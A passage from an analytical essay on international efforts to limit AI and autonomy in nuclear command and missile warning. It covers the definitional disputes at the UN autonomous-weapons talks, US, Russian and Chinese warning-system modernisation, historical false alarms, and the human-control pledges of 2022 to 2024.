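Delegates did not agree on whether LAWS existed. Russia complained that some states applied the term to automated weapons already in wide use, while others reserved it for future machines with high-level AI. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, notes in *What are LAWS?* that simple autonomous functions are decades old and gives mines as an example, because a mine explodes without anyone deciding at that moment that it should. Whether a treaty covered all automation or only AI could matter a great deal for nuclear command. The automatic mode that Soviet leaders rejected for Perimeter would have followed fixed rules, so a treaty that banned only launches by AI would have allowed it.

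"Human in the loop" is often confused with "human on the loop", which means that a person supervises a machine and can intervene. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches being in the loop to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons, and being on the loop to weapons that an operator supervises. The difference matters most when the human does nothing, because a weapon with a human in the loop waits for an order, while one with a human on the loop fires unless someone stops it. If an attack killed a country's leaders or cut their communications, a nuclear system that needed their order would not launch, but one that needed their veto to stop it would.

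Officials confuse the two as well. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, corrects the common belief that US policy requires a human in the loop for autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense directive let supervised weapons defend bases and crewed vehicles against attacks that came too fast or in too great a number, provided the weapons did not select humans as targets.

The line between authorising an attack and informing the person who authorises it is also hard to draw, as China's 2022 paper shows. The paper divides the "killing chain" into observation, orientation, decision and action, and claims that autonomy outside this chain raises no humanitarian concern. But its example of such autonomy is a reconnaissance drone, and reconnaissance is a form of observation. This inconsistency may not matter much on a battlefield, where commanders can often check a drone's report against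 other evidence. A president with only minutes to respond to a missile warning has far less chance to do so.

The word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" was especially vague, and Russia doubted that anyone could develop criteria for how much control was enough. Governments also disagreed about the word "control". In 2021 most delegations wanted the group to adopt "human control" as its standard, but others, including Canada, Israel and the United States, opposed it, and delegates also considered "judgement" and "involvement". The choice of standard matters in practice because a human can authorise an attack without knowing what the weapon will hit. A commander might approve one strike on one tank, or might approve every strike a weapon makes in a certain area for a month without being able to know its targets. Supporters of meaningful human control would reject the month-long approval,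 but they had no agreed rule for cases between these two.

### How a definition blocks a treaty

A treaty banning every weapon that can identify, select and attack a target without human action would outlaw ships' guns and missile defences that many armed forces consider essential. Applied to NC3, the same approach would also outlaw automated warning systems already in service. States with these systems would refuse to sign or would demand exceptions. A treaty banning only weapons with China's five characteristics would avoid this problem, because no deployed weapon has all five. But it would change nothing, and Kania warned that it could implicitly legitimise every weapon it left out, so states that wanted a real ban would have good reason to refuse it.

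A compromise between these extremes might satisfy most governments, but the consensus rule makes it hard to reach. Under majority voting, a reluctant government has a reason to bargain because the others may go ahead without it. They can't do that under consensus, so a government that prefers no treaty to the draft can insist on its own definition indefinitely with little to lose.

Honest disagreement over the definition is difficult to tell from a delaying tactic. In November 2017, Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, which follows the talks for disarmament campaigners, recorded that Argentina wanted a precise definition, Sweden warned that a technical one would be difficult because the technology also has civilian uses, and Israel thought it was too early to define the weapons at all. A later issue accuses certain states of deliberately prolonging the search for a definition to prevent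 new rules. Russia's record gives this accusation some support. In 2018 Russia held that the talks could hardly advance without a working definition, but in 2021 it told the group that existing law was sufficient, so an agreed definition would probably not have changed its vote.

### The chair's paper of 2021

In August 2021, for example, the GGE's chair, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, circulated a draft paper of possible recommendations for the convention's review conference that December. In *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, Bruun follows the draft through 20 days of meetings, the most the group had ever held in a year.

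The chair borrowed a Franco-German idea under which states would prohibit "fully autonomous" weapons and regulate "partially autonomous" ones. In *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development* (2021), France proposed leaving out some systems altogether, including those that are remotely piloted, automated, or autonomous only in minor functions. Several delegations doubted that anyone could regulate weapons by their level of autonomy.

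Campaigners had a different complaint. In its *CCW Group of Governmental Experts August 2021 meeting analysis* (2021), the non-governmental organisation Article 36 welcomed the draft as a basis for discussion, but criticised it for not clearly calling for a legal response and for not recognising the need to ban systems that target people. It also considered the French idea of a fully autonomous weapon "fantastical", because it meant a weapon outside all human control and any chain of command.

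Delegations also disagreed over the word "lethal". India, Israel and Russia insisted on keeping it, but most delegations wanted to drop it because a weapon can violate the laws of war without killing anyone. The chair revised the paper in September, but the group could not agree on "human control" either. It came closer to agreeing to regulate weapons by how armed forces use them instead of by their level of autonomy, and to prohibit any that cannot be used lawfully. Both measures would have made the general definition less important.

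In December the chair proposed a political declaration based on the paper, followed by a new mandate to work towards an "instrument". India, Turkey and the United States thought the declaration went too far, while Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico wanted it to be more ambitious. Russia wanted only to renew the 2019 mandate. On the last day the substance was removed from the report. Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021) names the United States, Britain, India and Russia among the states that used the consensus rule to block it, whereas SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, puts much of the blame on Russia, India and Cuba. Cuba favoured a binding treaty, so the objectors cannot all have shared Russia's reasons.

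The chair could only issue the text as a summary under his own name. On 17 December the review conference failed to agree to open negotiations. Four years later the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), drafted ahead of the review conference of November 2026, described a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target". Delegates had accepted that wording only provisionally, and the phrase tying it to the convention's scope was still in square brackets, which mark disputed text.

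### A treaty without a definition

Some delegations thought the definition could wait. Chile argued in 2021 that states could leave it until they were negotiating a treaty. The United States had told the group in 2017 that it needed no working definition because, in its view, the existing laws of war already covered every weapon. In a later submission to the UN, the United States acknowledged that disagreement about which weapons were at issue had led to different views about the outcome.

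Chile's position has a good precedent in the NPT. The treaty forbids most of its members to manufacture or acquire nuclear weapons, but it does not define a nuclear weapon or explain when manufacture begins. It has nevertheless been in force since 1970, and nearly every state has joined. The UN General Assembly, where no government had a veto, endorsed it in 1968 by 95 votes to 4.

The NPT's negotiators could leave "nuclear weapon" undefined because nobody seriously disputed what a nuclear bomb was. The one troublesome borderline case was nuclear explosives for civil engineering works such as canals, which they covered by adding "other nuclear explosive devices" to the ban. They did define "nuclear-weapon state", the term that mattered most politically, as a state that had manufactured and exploded a device before 1 January 1967. Inspectors verify compliance by keeping account of uranium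 and plutonium, which they can weigh, so they don't have to recognise a weapon.

Autonomy has none of these advantages. Much of the equipment in service is borderline, and inspectors have no material to weigh. Chile was right that governments can agree on a treaty without a definition, but only where they already agree on the main cases. They are much closer to agreeing on a machine that starts a nuclear war on its own than on autonomous weapons in general.

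### The American commission's nuclear proposal

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018, used the dispute over definitions in its final report of March 2021. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* opposes a global ban on autonomous weapons and gives the "basic definitional problem" as its first reason. The commission thought it might be impossible to define the banned weapons clearly without restricting too much of what American forces already had. It also expected states to refuse inspectors access to the code in their weapons, and Russia and China to break their promises.

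Even so, the commission recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and press Russia and China to do the same. This wording avoids most of the dispute in Geneva because it specifies a human act instead of a class of machines. It rules out launches by a machine alone, whether the machine follows fixed rules or uses trained software. It also rules out a system that fires unless someone stops it, because failing to object is not authorisation. It does not settle how much the person giving the order must know or understand.

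NSCAI conceded that nobody could verify such promises but thought they could still be stabilising, and compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Its reasoning better fits what game theorists call an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating even if it is sure the other will cooperate, so an unverifiable promise has little effect. The commission assumed instead that a government confident of its rivals' restraint would have less reason to build a risky launch system of its own. Promises can help in an assurance game because each side is willing to hold back as long as it expects the other to.

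The argument works only if fear of rivals is the main reason for automating a launch. In an endnote, the commission admitted that leaders might also automate launches because they trusted machines more than people to carry out their orders, and that a political agreement would be unlikely to change their minds. The commission also had some reason to doubt that China would agree, because Chinese representatives in unofficial talks had hesitated to say that their government would make an equivalent commitment. If Russia or China refused, the commission wanted the United States to organise international pressure against them.

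Another endnote excluded missile warning from the proposal. The commission thought AI should assist with early warning, launch detection and combining data from several sensors, partly because it might eliminate false alarms.

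## Modernising missile warning and the fear of being constrained, 2018 to 2026

The commission's exception for missile warning suited what the Pentagon was already buying. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review had described American NC3 as a Cold War legacy, last comprehensively updated almost three decades earlier. That year the Air Force started work on a new generation of warning satellites. Russia was replacing a Soviet warning system, and China was building its first extensive one. Proposals to limit AI in early warning therefore reached all three governments while they were still deciding what the new equipment should do.

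### What the United States is replacing

The Congressional Budget Office (2025) projects that American command, communications and early-warning systems will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034, including $79 billion for modernisation. General Anthony J. Cotton (2025), then head of US Strategic Command, described the work to a Senate subcommittee under three headings: detect, decide and direct. Detection covers radars, satellites and intelligence. Decision covers the links that let the president confer with advisers, and direction covers the links that carry orders to the forces. The projects include replacements for the flying command post and for the aircraft that relay orders to submarines.

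The satellites are the best documented in public sources. In September 2026 the Space Force retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, which first put a satellite into orbit in 1970, as Albon reported in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (2026). Their successor, the Space Based Infrared System, is still operating, and the Pentagon is building four more groups of satellites. The dates and costs in the table come from *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. "OPIR" stands for overhead persistent infrared. Totals marked "about" are calculated from GAO's figures for the cost of software and its share of the total cost.

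| Programme | Satellites | Latest launch dates | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next Gen OPIR, high fixed orbit | 2 | First no earlier than October 2026 | About $6 billion |
| Next Gen OPIR, polar orbit | 2 | September 2028 and September 2030 | $4.1 billion in two contract phases |
| Medium orbit, first batch | 12 | May 2027 and February 2028 | About $2.8 billion |
| Tracking Layer, low orbit | Three batches, with 72 in the third | First batch no earlier than May 2026, the others from spring 2027 and spring 2029 | About $2.8 billion for the first batch |

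Several of these dates have slipped. The first batch of medium-orbit satellites is now scheduled eight months later than it was a year ago, and the first Tracking Layer launch is 13 months behind the original plan. The Tracking Layer is part of a larger low-orbit network that also relays data and will cost nearly $35 billion through fiscal year 2029. The network's satellites last about five years, so the Pentagon will have to keep buying them. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) found that the Pentagon has no reliable estimate of the network's lifetime cost.

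The Pentagon is moving missile warning to low orbit for two main reasons. Hypersonic missiles are harder for the current satellites to detect and track, and a handful of satellites in fixed positions would be easy targets in a war. But a satellite in low orbit sees any one place for only about ten minutes, so the network must pass each missile's track from one satellite to the next. The satellite's own speed also makes it harder to separate a missile from the background. A processor on board will pick out possible missiles from the infrared images, work out their paths and send the results to the ground in a standard format. Fixed rules can do this work, but trained software is also an obvious candidate.

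### Russia and China

Russia's Soviet-era warning satellites had stopped working by early 2015. Russia launched six satellites of a new type, Tundra, between 2015 and 2022. It has also built new Voronezh radars to replace older ones, some of which stood in countries that became independent in 1991. In November 2020 Vladimir Putin said that a new, heavily protected command post for the nuclear forces was nearly finished. Russia publishes no budget or schedule comparable to the American ones, and its officials have said much less about what AI might do in these systems.

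Putin also disclosed in 2019 that Russia was helping China build a missile-warning system. The best public evidence of what China has done since comes from the Pentagon's December 2025 annual report to Congress, which is a hedged assessment by a rival. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, notes that the nuclear section is shorter than before because the Pentagon now includes only newer information, so it has not necessarily withdrawn the earlier findings that the report omits.

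For decades China kept a small nuclear force that it planned to use only after absorbing a nuclear attack. The Pentagon thinks China now wants an "early warning counterstrike", which would let it fire before the attacker's warheads land. In a passage quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*, the Pentagon calls this "similar to launch on warning" and judges that China "probably made progress" towards it in 2024.

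Erickson (2025), a specialist on the Chinese military, relays the Pentagon's finding that Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within about 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre in three or four minutes. Large radars can then confirm the warning. The Pentagon also believes that China has loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuelled missiles, "very likely intended to support" the new posture (Breaking Defense, 2025). In December 2024, according to the Heritage Foundation's summary, Chinese forces fired several long-range missiles in quick succession from a training centre.

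The exercise and the satellites together make a good case that China is acquiring the ability to launch on warning. A force that expects to ride out an attack has less need to practise firing several missiles quickly. The 320 silos Cotton counts are weak evidence on their own, because a government might build that many simply to make an attacker use up warheads. None of this shows whether Chinese leaders would launch on warning, and how much AI China uses in passing warnings from satellites to commanders is not publicly known.

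### What officials want AI to do

Cotton told the senators that Strategic Command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also wants modernisation to "expand Presidential decision space", meaning the time and information a president has to make a choice. He had made the same argument by October 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. Accelerating decisions and expanding decision space are compatible only if people use the time saved to think.

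Cotton's most concrete example in 2025 was cybersecurity. Strategic Command is improving its ability to detect attempts to break into the command networks, and he expects AI to help it understand and respond to them in time. Proposals to limit AI in NC3 rarely mention this use, although a ban on all AI in these systems would forbid it.

Cotton promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision to start or end nuclear use. This includes warning and advice when an action counts as critical, though Strategic Command would presumably decide which actions do. He also complained, according to Breaking Defense, of "disparate data formats and lengthy timelines", which held up the work of bringing the command's data together for AI to use.

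### Three false alarms

Officials who want better software can point to frightening failures in older systems. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and called off the alert within minutes.

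On 3 June 1980, and again three days later, a faulty chip in a communications computer at the same headquarters put the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. But officers rejected the warning because the numbers changed without any pattern and differed between command posts, and the sensors again showed no attack.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system raised an alarm after registering sunlight reflected from high clouds as the exhaust of five American missiles. The system had entered service only the year before. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the alarm as false because he did not trust the new system and thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radars later found nothing. Even if he had reported an attack, the Soviet procedure described by Podvig would normally have delayed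 retaliation until nuclear explosions confirmed the attack.

AI would have helped more with some of these false alarms than with others. A simple error check could have caught the bad messages of 1980, and keeping test data off the live computers would have prevented the alarm of 1979. The 1983 case suits trained software best, because telling sunlight from rocket exhaust requires recognising patterns. But the warning system was new, and its designers would have needed examples of such reflections before they could train a program on them. China's warning satellites are also fairly new, so their operators may still encounter unfamiliar reflections.

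In both American cases the sensors worked properly, but the computers that handled their data produced errors. Officers caught the errors by checking the original sources directly.

### How often an alarm would be right

An illustrative example, with invented numbers, shows why this matters. Suppose that a warning system examines events such as bright spots in an infrared image, and that the chance of any one event being a nuclear attack is 1 in 1,000,000. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm for 1 in 10,000 harmless events. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is right:

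$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f}$$

Here *p* is the chance of an attack before the alarm, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The answer is about 1%. Harmless events outnumber attacks so heavily that even an accurate sensor produces far more false alarms than real ones.

The table shows the rule applied to 100 million events. On these assumptions, 100 of them would be attacks. With two sensors, the system raises an alarm only if both sensors do.

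| Arrangement | Real alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, false-alarm rate 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 10,000 | About 1% |
| One sensor, false-alarm rate 1 in 100,000 | 99 | 1,000 | About 9% |
| Two independent sensors, each 1 in 10,000 | 98 | 1 | About 99% |
| The same two sensors with a shared cause of error, 1 in 100,000 | 98 | 1,001 | About 9% |

Supporters of AI can cite the first two rows. If trained software cut the false-alarm rate tenfold, officers would face 9,000 fewer false alarms, and each remaining alarm would deserve much more attention. A treaty banning such software would keep the worse system in service.

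Critics can cite the last two. A second sensor of ordinary quality helps far more than making the first ten times better, because two independent sensors rarely err on the same event. This is the reasoning behind the American rule of dual phenomenology. But a fault that affects both sensors at once removes nearly all of the benefit, even if it occurs only once in 100,000 events.

Software that merges data from a satellite and a radar can introduce such a fault. Even if the sensors work on different principles, a mistake in the program that interprets both can make them appear to agree. The same could happen with two separate programs trained on the same flawed data. In the example, the shared fault would have to be rarer than about 1 in 10 million for an alarm to be right 90% of the time.

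This argument is more about how engineers arrange the software than whether it uses AI. The 1979 alarm had a shared cause even though no trained software was involved. A designer could use AI to clean up each sensor's data separately and show officers both results without merging them. The Tracking Layer may also add some independence, because its managers expect more than one satellite to see any given place at a time, and two satellites at different angles are unlikely to catch the same reflection of the sun. But both satellites would still measure infrared light and might share software. If they sent only finished tracks to the ground, officers would also have less original data to check than their predecessors had in 1979.

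The result also depends heavily on *p*. In a crisis that raised the chance of an attack to 1 in 1,000 per event, an alarm from the single ordinary sensor would be right about 91% of the time. If leaders wrongly believed they were in such a crisis, they would be 91% confident in an alarm that had only a 1% chance of being right. No improvement to the sensor would correct their mistaken belief, which is a good reason to take seriously Agahi's warning that software may lack the political context needed to recognise a threat.

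### Why governments resist limits on warning software

Governments' best argument against a ban is that it could cause the kind of accident it was supposed to prevent. Better software in one country also benefits others, because Americans are safer if Russian and Chinese officers receive fewer false alarms. A government that sincerely wanted to reduce the danger of accidental war could oppose limits on detection on safety grounds alone.

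Software can save time by sorting data and preparing a briefing faster, and an extra minute could matter to a president who has fewer than ten. But it cannot help radar detect a missile that is still below the horizon. Until the missile rises above it, the only way to save more time is to act on the satellite's evidence without confirmation from radar.

Governments are also afraid of falling behind. Cotton spoke of adversaries' progress. His successor, Richard Correll, wants AI for advantage in decisions and in war, and described the stakes as a matter of which nation fully harnesses it first, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. Secrecy makes this fear worse, because a government that has to guess at its rivals' progress has reason to guess high.

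This fear is less justified for missile warning alone, because a rival that gets better at recognising false alarms does not become more able to hurt anyone. But the Pentagon also intends the Tracking Layer's warning satellites to support missile defence, and software that tracks a missile well enough to warn of it may also help an interceptor hit it. A state with better defences could hope to weaken an enemy's retaliation, which is a real advantage. Governments would find it hard to accept limits on using the software for warning without giving up some of its value for missile defence.

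Even a government that shared the critics' worries might not want to bind itself yet, reasoning that it would lose little by waiting. If trained software later turned out to cut false alarms tenfold, a government that had renounced it would have to do without the improvement or alarm its rivals by leaving the treaty. If the software turned out to be useless, any government could decline to buy it without a treaty.

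This reasoning overlooks that a limit would also stop a rival from installing a bad warning program, whose false alarm could lead the rival to fire missiles at the government that preferred to wait. Negotiators could ease some of the worry about flexibility by including an expiry date or a scheduled review. But governments know their own plans and can only guess at the mistakes of others, which helps explain why they give more weight to the options they might lose.

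### What the critics fear

Critics doubt that faster systems will give leaders more time. The Arms Control Association expects AI to reduce the time available for human judgment, partly because war as a whole will move faster. China's new posture could also shorten decision time. A government that plans to retaliate only after an attack does not have to decide in the first half-hour, because its surviving forces can fire later. Once it can detect missiles within minutes and launch before they land, its leaders must decide before impact whether to do so, and better warning would then leave them less time than they had before.

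The second worry is that AI systems often project confidence when they are wrong, as the Arms Control Association notes. In the example above, a program that treated the two sensors as independent would display 99% when the true figure was 9%, and the officer reading the screen would have no way to tell. Researchers have studied how readily people defer to machines, and a president with only a few minutes to decide would probably not be especially hard to persuade.

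Agahi finds a precedent in conventional war. American forces used AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets during the 2026 war against Iran, which made targeting much faster. On 28 February a strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi presents it as an example of the danger of relying on assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. The strike is a reminder that bad information can pass through a quick process and lead to an attack, although choosing targets differs from recognising a missile, and one strike is not enough to estimate how often warning software would fail.

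The most difficult objection to answer is that nobody can test these systems against a real large-scale attack. Missile tests and space launches provide real data on what a rocket looks like, but not on how a large attack would look to damaged sensors under electronic interference. Rare errors are hard to measure even in peacetime. As a rule of thumb, if a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that the shared fault in the example was rarer than 1 in 10 million would therefore take about 30 million trials under representative conditions without a failure. Simulations could provide that many trials, but engineers would have to know in advance which unusual conditions to simulate, which they did not in 1983.

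The Pentagon is already struggling with ordinary software. GAO reports that testers found many anomalies in the flight software for the first Next Gen OPIR sensor, and the subcontractor had to put its staff on a round-the-clock schedule. The agency that runs the Tracking Layer plans its first operational demonstration for January 2027, 13 months after it awarded contracts for the third batch, so engineers will have little chance to apply what they learn from one batch to the next. Shanahan adds that interactions between nuclear systems and the conventional ones around them are not well understood, so testing the warning software by itself would not be enough.

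The Arms Control Association suggests two steps that don't require a ban. Governments would hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation, and they would move away from plans for prompt retaliation. The second step would do more to protect leaders from a false alarm than any rule about software, because a government that does not intend to fire on warning can wait to see whether the warning is true. But the United States wants to keep the option of launching on warning, and China seems to be acquiring it.

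### Whether there is still time to agree

The satellite programmes support Perry World House's reply that armed forces adopt new technology slowly enough to leave time for an agreement. According to GAO, major American weapons programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver their first capability, and Cotton's complaints about data suggest that AI will not spread through NC3 quickly. Low-orbit satellites wear out in about five years, and the Pentagon awards contracts for a new batch every two years. If governments agreed on a limit, they could apply it to the next batch without scrapping satellites already in orbit.

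Governments may have less time than these figures suggest to agree on limits before redesign becomes expensive. In the year before Cotton's testimony, Strategic Command published three documents on what future NC3 should be able to do, and it expected to finish six more in fiscal year 2025. Once such requirements are written into contracts, changing them becomes expensive. The managers of the polar satellites told GAO that redesign at their stage would mean costly rework and probably long delays. Ground software is easier to change, so a government could add AI to an old system much faster than it could build a new one. Slow procurement gives diplomats several years to negotiate, but it does not make governments more willing to do so.

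## Pledges of human control, 2022 to 2024

Between 2022 and 2024, American diplomacy roughly followed the course NSCAI had recommended in 2021. The United States publicly promised that humans would keep control of its nuclear weapons, then pressed China and Russia to make the same promise. The table lists the resulting texts, none of which is legally binding.

| Text | Who joined | Where it requires a human |
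|---|---|---|
| Three-power working paper, July 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Informing and executing a decision |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | United States | Informing and executing the president's decision |
| US political declaration, February 2023 | United States | Informing and executing a decision |
| Revised US declaration, November 2023 | 54 states by March 2024, including Britain and France | No nuclear clause |
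| Seoul Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | 61 states, including the United States | "All actions" concerning nuclear use |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |

China joined only the Lima statement, and Russia joined none of them.

### The promises of 2022

In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), dated 29 July, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised "human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The paper came out before the posture review, which contains the better-known American promise. The three states described their commitment as long-standing policy and listed it seventh among nine measures they hoped the NPT review conference would endorse. Other measures included secure communication links between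 capitals and procedures that give leaders enough time in a crisis.

The conference ended that August without an agreed document. China and Russia had not helped to write the paper, although all five governments had issued a joint statement on preventing nuclear war in January. Russia had since invaded Ukraine, and the paper condemned both the invasion and Russia's "reckless nuclear actions", so Russia could hardly have endorsed it.

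The Pentagon published the unclassified posture review on 27 October, according to the Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022). In the review, the U.S. Department of Defense (2022) promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The promise comes at the end of a paragraph about accidental and unauthorised launches, in which the Pentagon also stated that it did not rely on launching under attack and that leaders would have time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios. It presented the human in the loop as another safeguard against such launches.

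Neither sentence mentions AI, so both apply to machines that follow fixed rules as well as to trained software, and either would rule out the automatic mode that Soviet officials once considered for Perimeter. The American version is slightly more exact because it names the president as the person who decides. The three-power version has to suit three constitutions, and "sovereign decisions" leaves open who makes them.

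### The clause that disappeared

In February 2023 the State Department sought other countries' support for the same idea by launching a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp 2024) quotes the declaration's nuclear clause, which repeats the three-power formula almost word for word but begins "States should maintain" instead of "we will maintain".

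A government could honor the clause by keeping humans involved in every critical action and still give them AI to work with, as the Pentagon intended to do. Some coverage overstated the clause, including DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI*, which described it as a call to keep AI out of nuclear weapons employment altogether.

No other country publicly endorsed the February version. The United States then negotiated a new one, which omitted the nuclear clause, and on 1 November Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states supported it. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) reproduces its full text. Steene, a Pentagon official, had helped to develop the declaration.

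Most of the other changes were small, and some made the text stronger. States now had to take "proactive" steps against unintended bias, rather than the "deliberate" steps in the February version. They had to make the design of military AI transparent to their own defence personnel as well as auditable by them. A new passage dealt with automation bias. Depp also reports that the revision dropped a commitment to keep discussing how to apply the principles, but the text that Steene and Jenks reproduce still contains one.

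Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* quotes the best evidence on why the United States removed the clause, a speech at the UN on 13 November by Bonnie Jenkins, then the under secretary of state for arms control. Jenkins said that many governments had welcomed the statement, but that consultations had shown that the connection between AI and nuclear weapons needed much more discussion. The United States took the clause out, she said, "so that it did not become a stumbling block for States to endorse". She did not say which governments had objected or on what grounds.

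Depp writes, more specifically, that many signatories did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. A government that wants nuclear weapons abolished might well hesitate to endorse rules for how others should use them. Depp names no source for this, but the list of supporters fits it fairly well. Austria, a leading advocate of the 2017 treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons, accepted the shortened declaration and agreed to help chair its working groups. Lawfare assumes that China was among the governments that balked and considers it unclear who the others were. If Washington removed the clause partly to attract China, it failed. Wang, reporting for the *South China Morning Post*, counted 45 countries that had joined by mid-November and noted China's absence.

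The deletion did not release any nuclear-armed state from a commitment. Britain and France, the only other nuclear powers known to have endorsed the declaration, had already made the same commitment in 2022. As of March 2024, India, Pakistan and Israel had neither joined nor made statements about human control, according to Depp. But Washington lost the chance to have dozens of countries without nuclear weapons describe human control as the standard for those that had them.

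The rest of the declaration still has some bearing on NC3. Steene and Jenks explain that "military AI capabilities" include not only weapons but also decision support and software that combines intelligence and surveillance data. They understand AI broadly, as the ability of machines to do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence. An endorsing government that installed trained software in a missile-warning centre should therefore test it rigorously, train its users to resist automation bias and have senior officials oversee it. The government should also be able to switch the software off if it behaved in unintended ways. These precautions are sensible, and in some respects more practical than the deleted clause, but none of them requires a human to decide on a launch.

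### The Seoul blueprint

Ten months later, in September 2024, South Korea hosted the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, after the first in The Hague. Delegates adopted a "Blueprint for Action" that, as quoted by Fortune (2024), called it essential to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions … concerning nuclear weapons employment". The quoted words match the beginning and end of the three-power formula. Because they refer to "all actions" and not only the decision itself, the blueprint appears to cover the work of informing leaders too. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, listed the nuclear passage among three points in the document that could matter most for future norms.

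*Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) reports that 61 of the 96 participating countries endorsed the framework. South Korea, the Netherlands and Singapore, which ran the summit together, had all joined the American declaration after it lost its nuclear clause. The endorsements show that a military AI document can include a nuclear clause and still attract about 60 governments. The original objectors had not necessarily changed their minds, since some of them may have been among the 35 countries that did not endorse the framework.

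China sent a delegation but did not endorse the blueprint. At the first summit, in 2023, it had supported a "call to action" that Lee describes as modest in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*. The blueprint covered much besides nuclear weapons, including legal reviews and data governance, so the refusal is not clear evidence of China's view of human control.

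### What Washington asked of Beijing

The United States had been asking China for a promise of its own for more than a year. In a speech in June 2023, Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, said that Washington would seek a global accord. Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* reported that the accord would specify that AI could never authorise nuclear use without a human in the decision loop. This proposal was already narrower than the Pentagon's 2022 promise, because it covered only authorisation.

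Before Biden met Xi Jinping at Woodside, California, in November 2023, the *South China Morning Post* cited unnamed sources who expected the two leaders to pledge a ban on AI in the control of nuclear warheads. The leaders made no such pledge, and the two sides did not set up formal talks on the subject. According to the *New York Times*, as quoted by Lawfare, Biden's aides said only that Sullivan would keep talking to Wang Yi, China's senior foreign policy official. The leaders did agree to work on the risks and safety of AI in general.

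According to The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly asked China and Russia in May 2024 for statements like those the United States, Britain and France had made. He said such a commitment would be very welcome among the P5.

Two weeks later, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first formal talks on AI. Accounts of the meeting conflict. The Washington Times (2024) reported in June that Tarun Chhabra, a technology director at the White House, had disclosed that China did not accept the American position, a refusal the newspaper placed at Geneva. But it paraphrased this part of his remarks and quoted him directly only on American policy. VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024) suggests that the Geneva talks did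 not cover nuclear decisions. China had evidently not agreed by June, but whether it rejected a specific proposal in Geneva is uncertain.

### Why Beijing held back

Chinese officials gave little public explanation, so most accounts of their motives are inference. Lawfare suggests several reasons. The two governments had hardly discussed military AI with each other before 2023. The United States had already committed itself to human control, so it could offer China nothing new in return for a matching promise. Lawfare also raises the possibility of "reactive devaluation", the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. On this view, Chinese officials could have agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons and still suspected any text from Washington.

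China's nuclear diplomacy probably mattered too. Since 1964 China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it has long wanted the other nuclear powers to promise the same. The United States keeps the option of first use. To Beijing, a rule about AI could seem minor coming from a government that refused the more important restraint. This is a plausible reason for China's reluctance, but it is inferred from China's general position, not from any known statement by its negotiators about AI.

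The evidence of distrust is firmer. The Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* reports that Beijing insisted on "mutual respect" when the two governments held arms control talks before the Woodside meeting. By June 2024, China had given no "substantive response" to three American proposals for reducing strategic risks and had declined to schedule another meeting, according to Liang and Kuramitsu's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (2024). American restrictions on advanced chip exports added to the suspicion. At Lima, Xi complained about them and warned that trust would suffer if Washington said one thing and did another.

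Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, nevertheless saw an opening for talks. He told the June conference where Chhabra also spoke that China was reluctant to discuss anything that might imply limits on its growing arsenal, but might talk about other nuclear issues, including AI. A statement on human control would not require China to give up any warheads.

### The Lima statement

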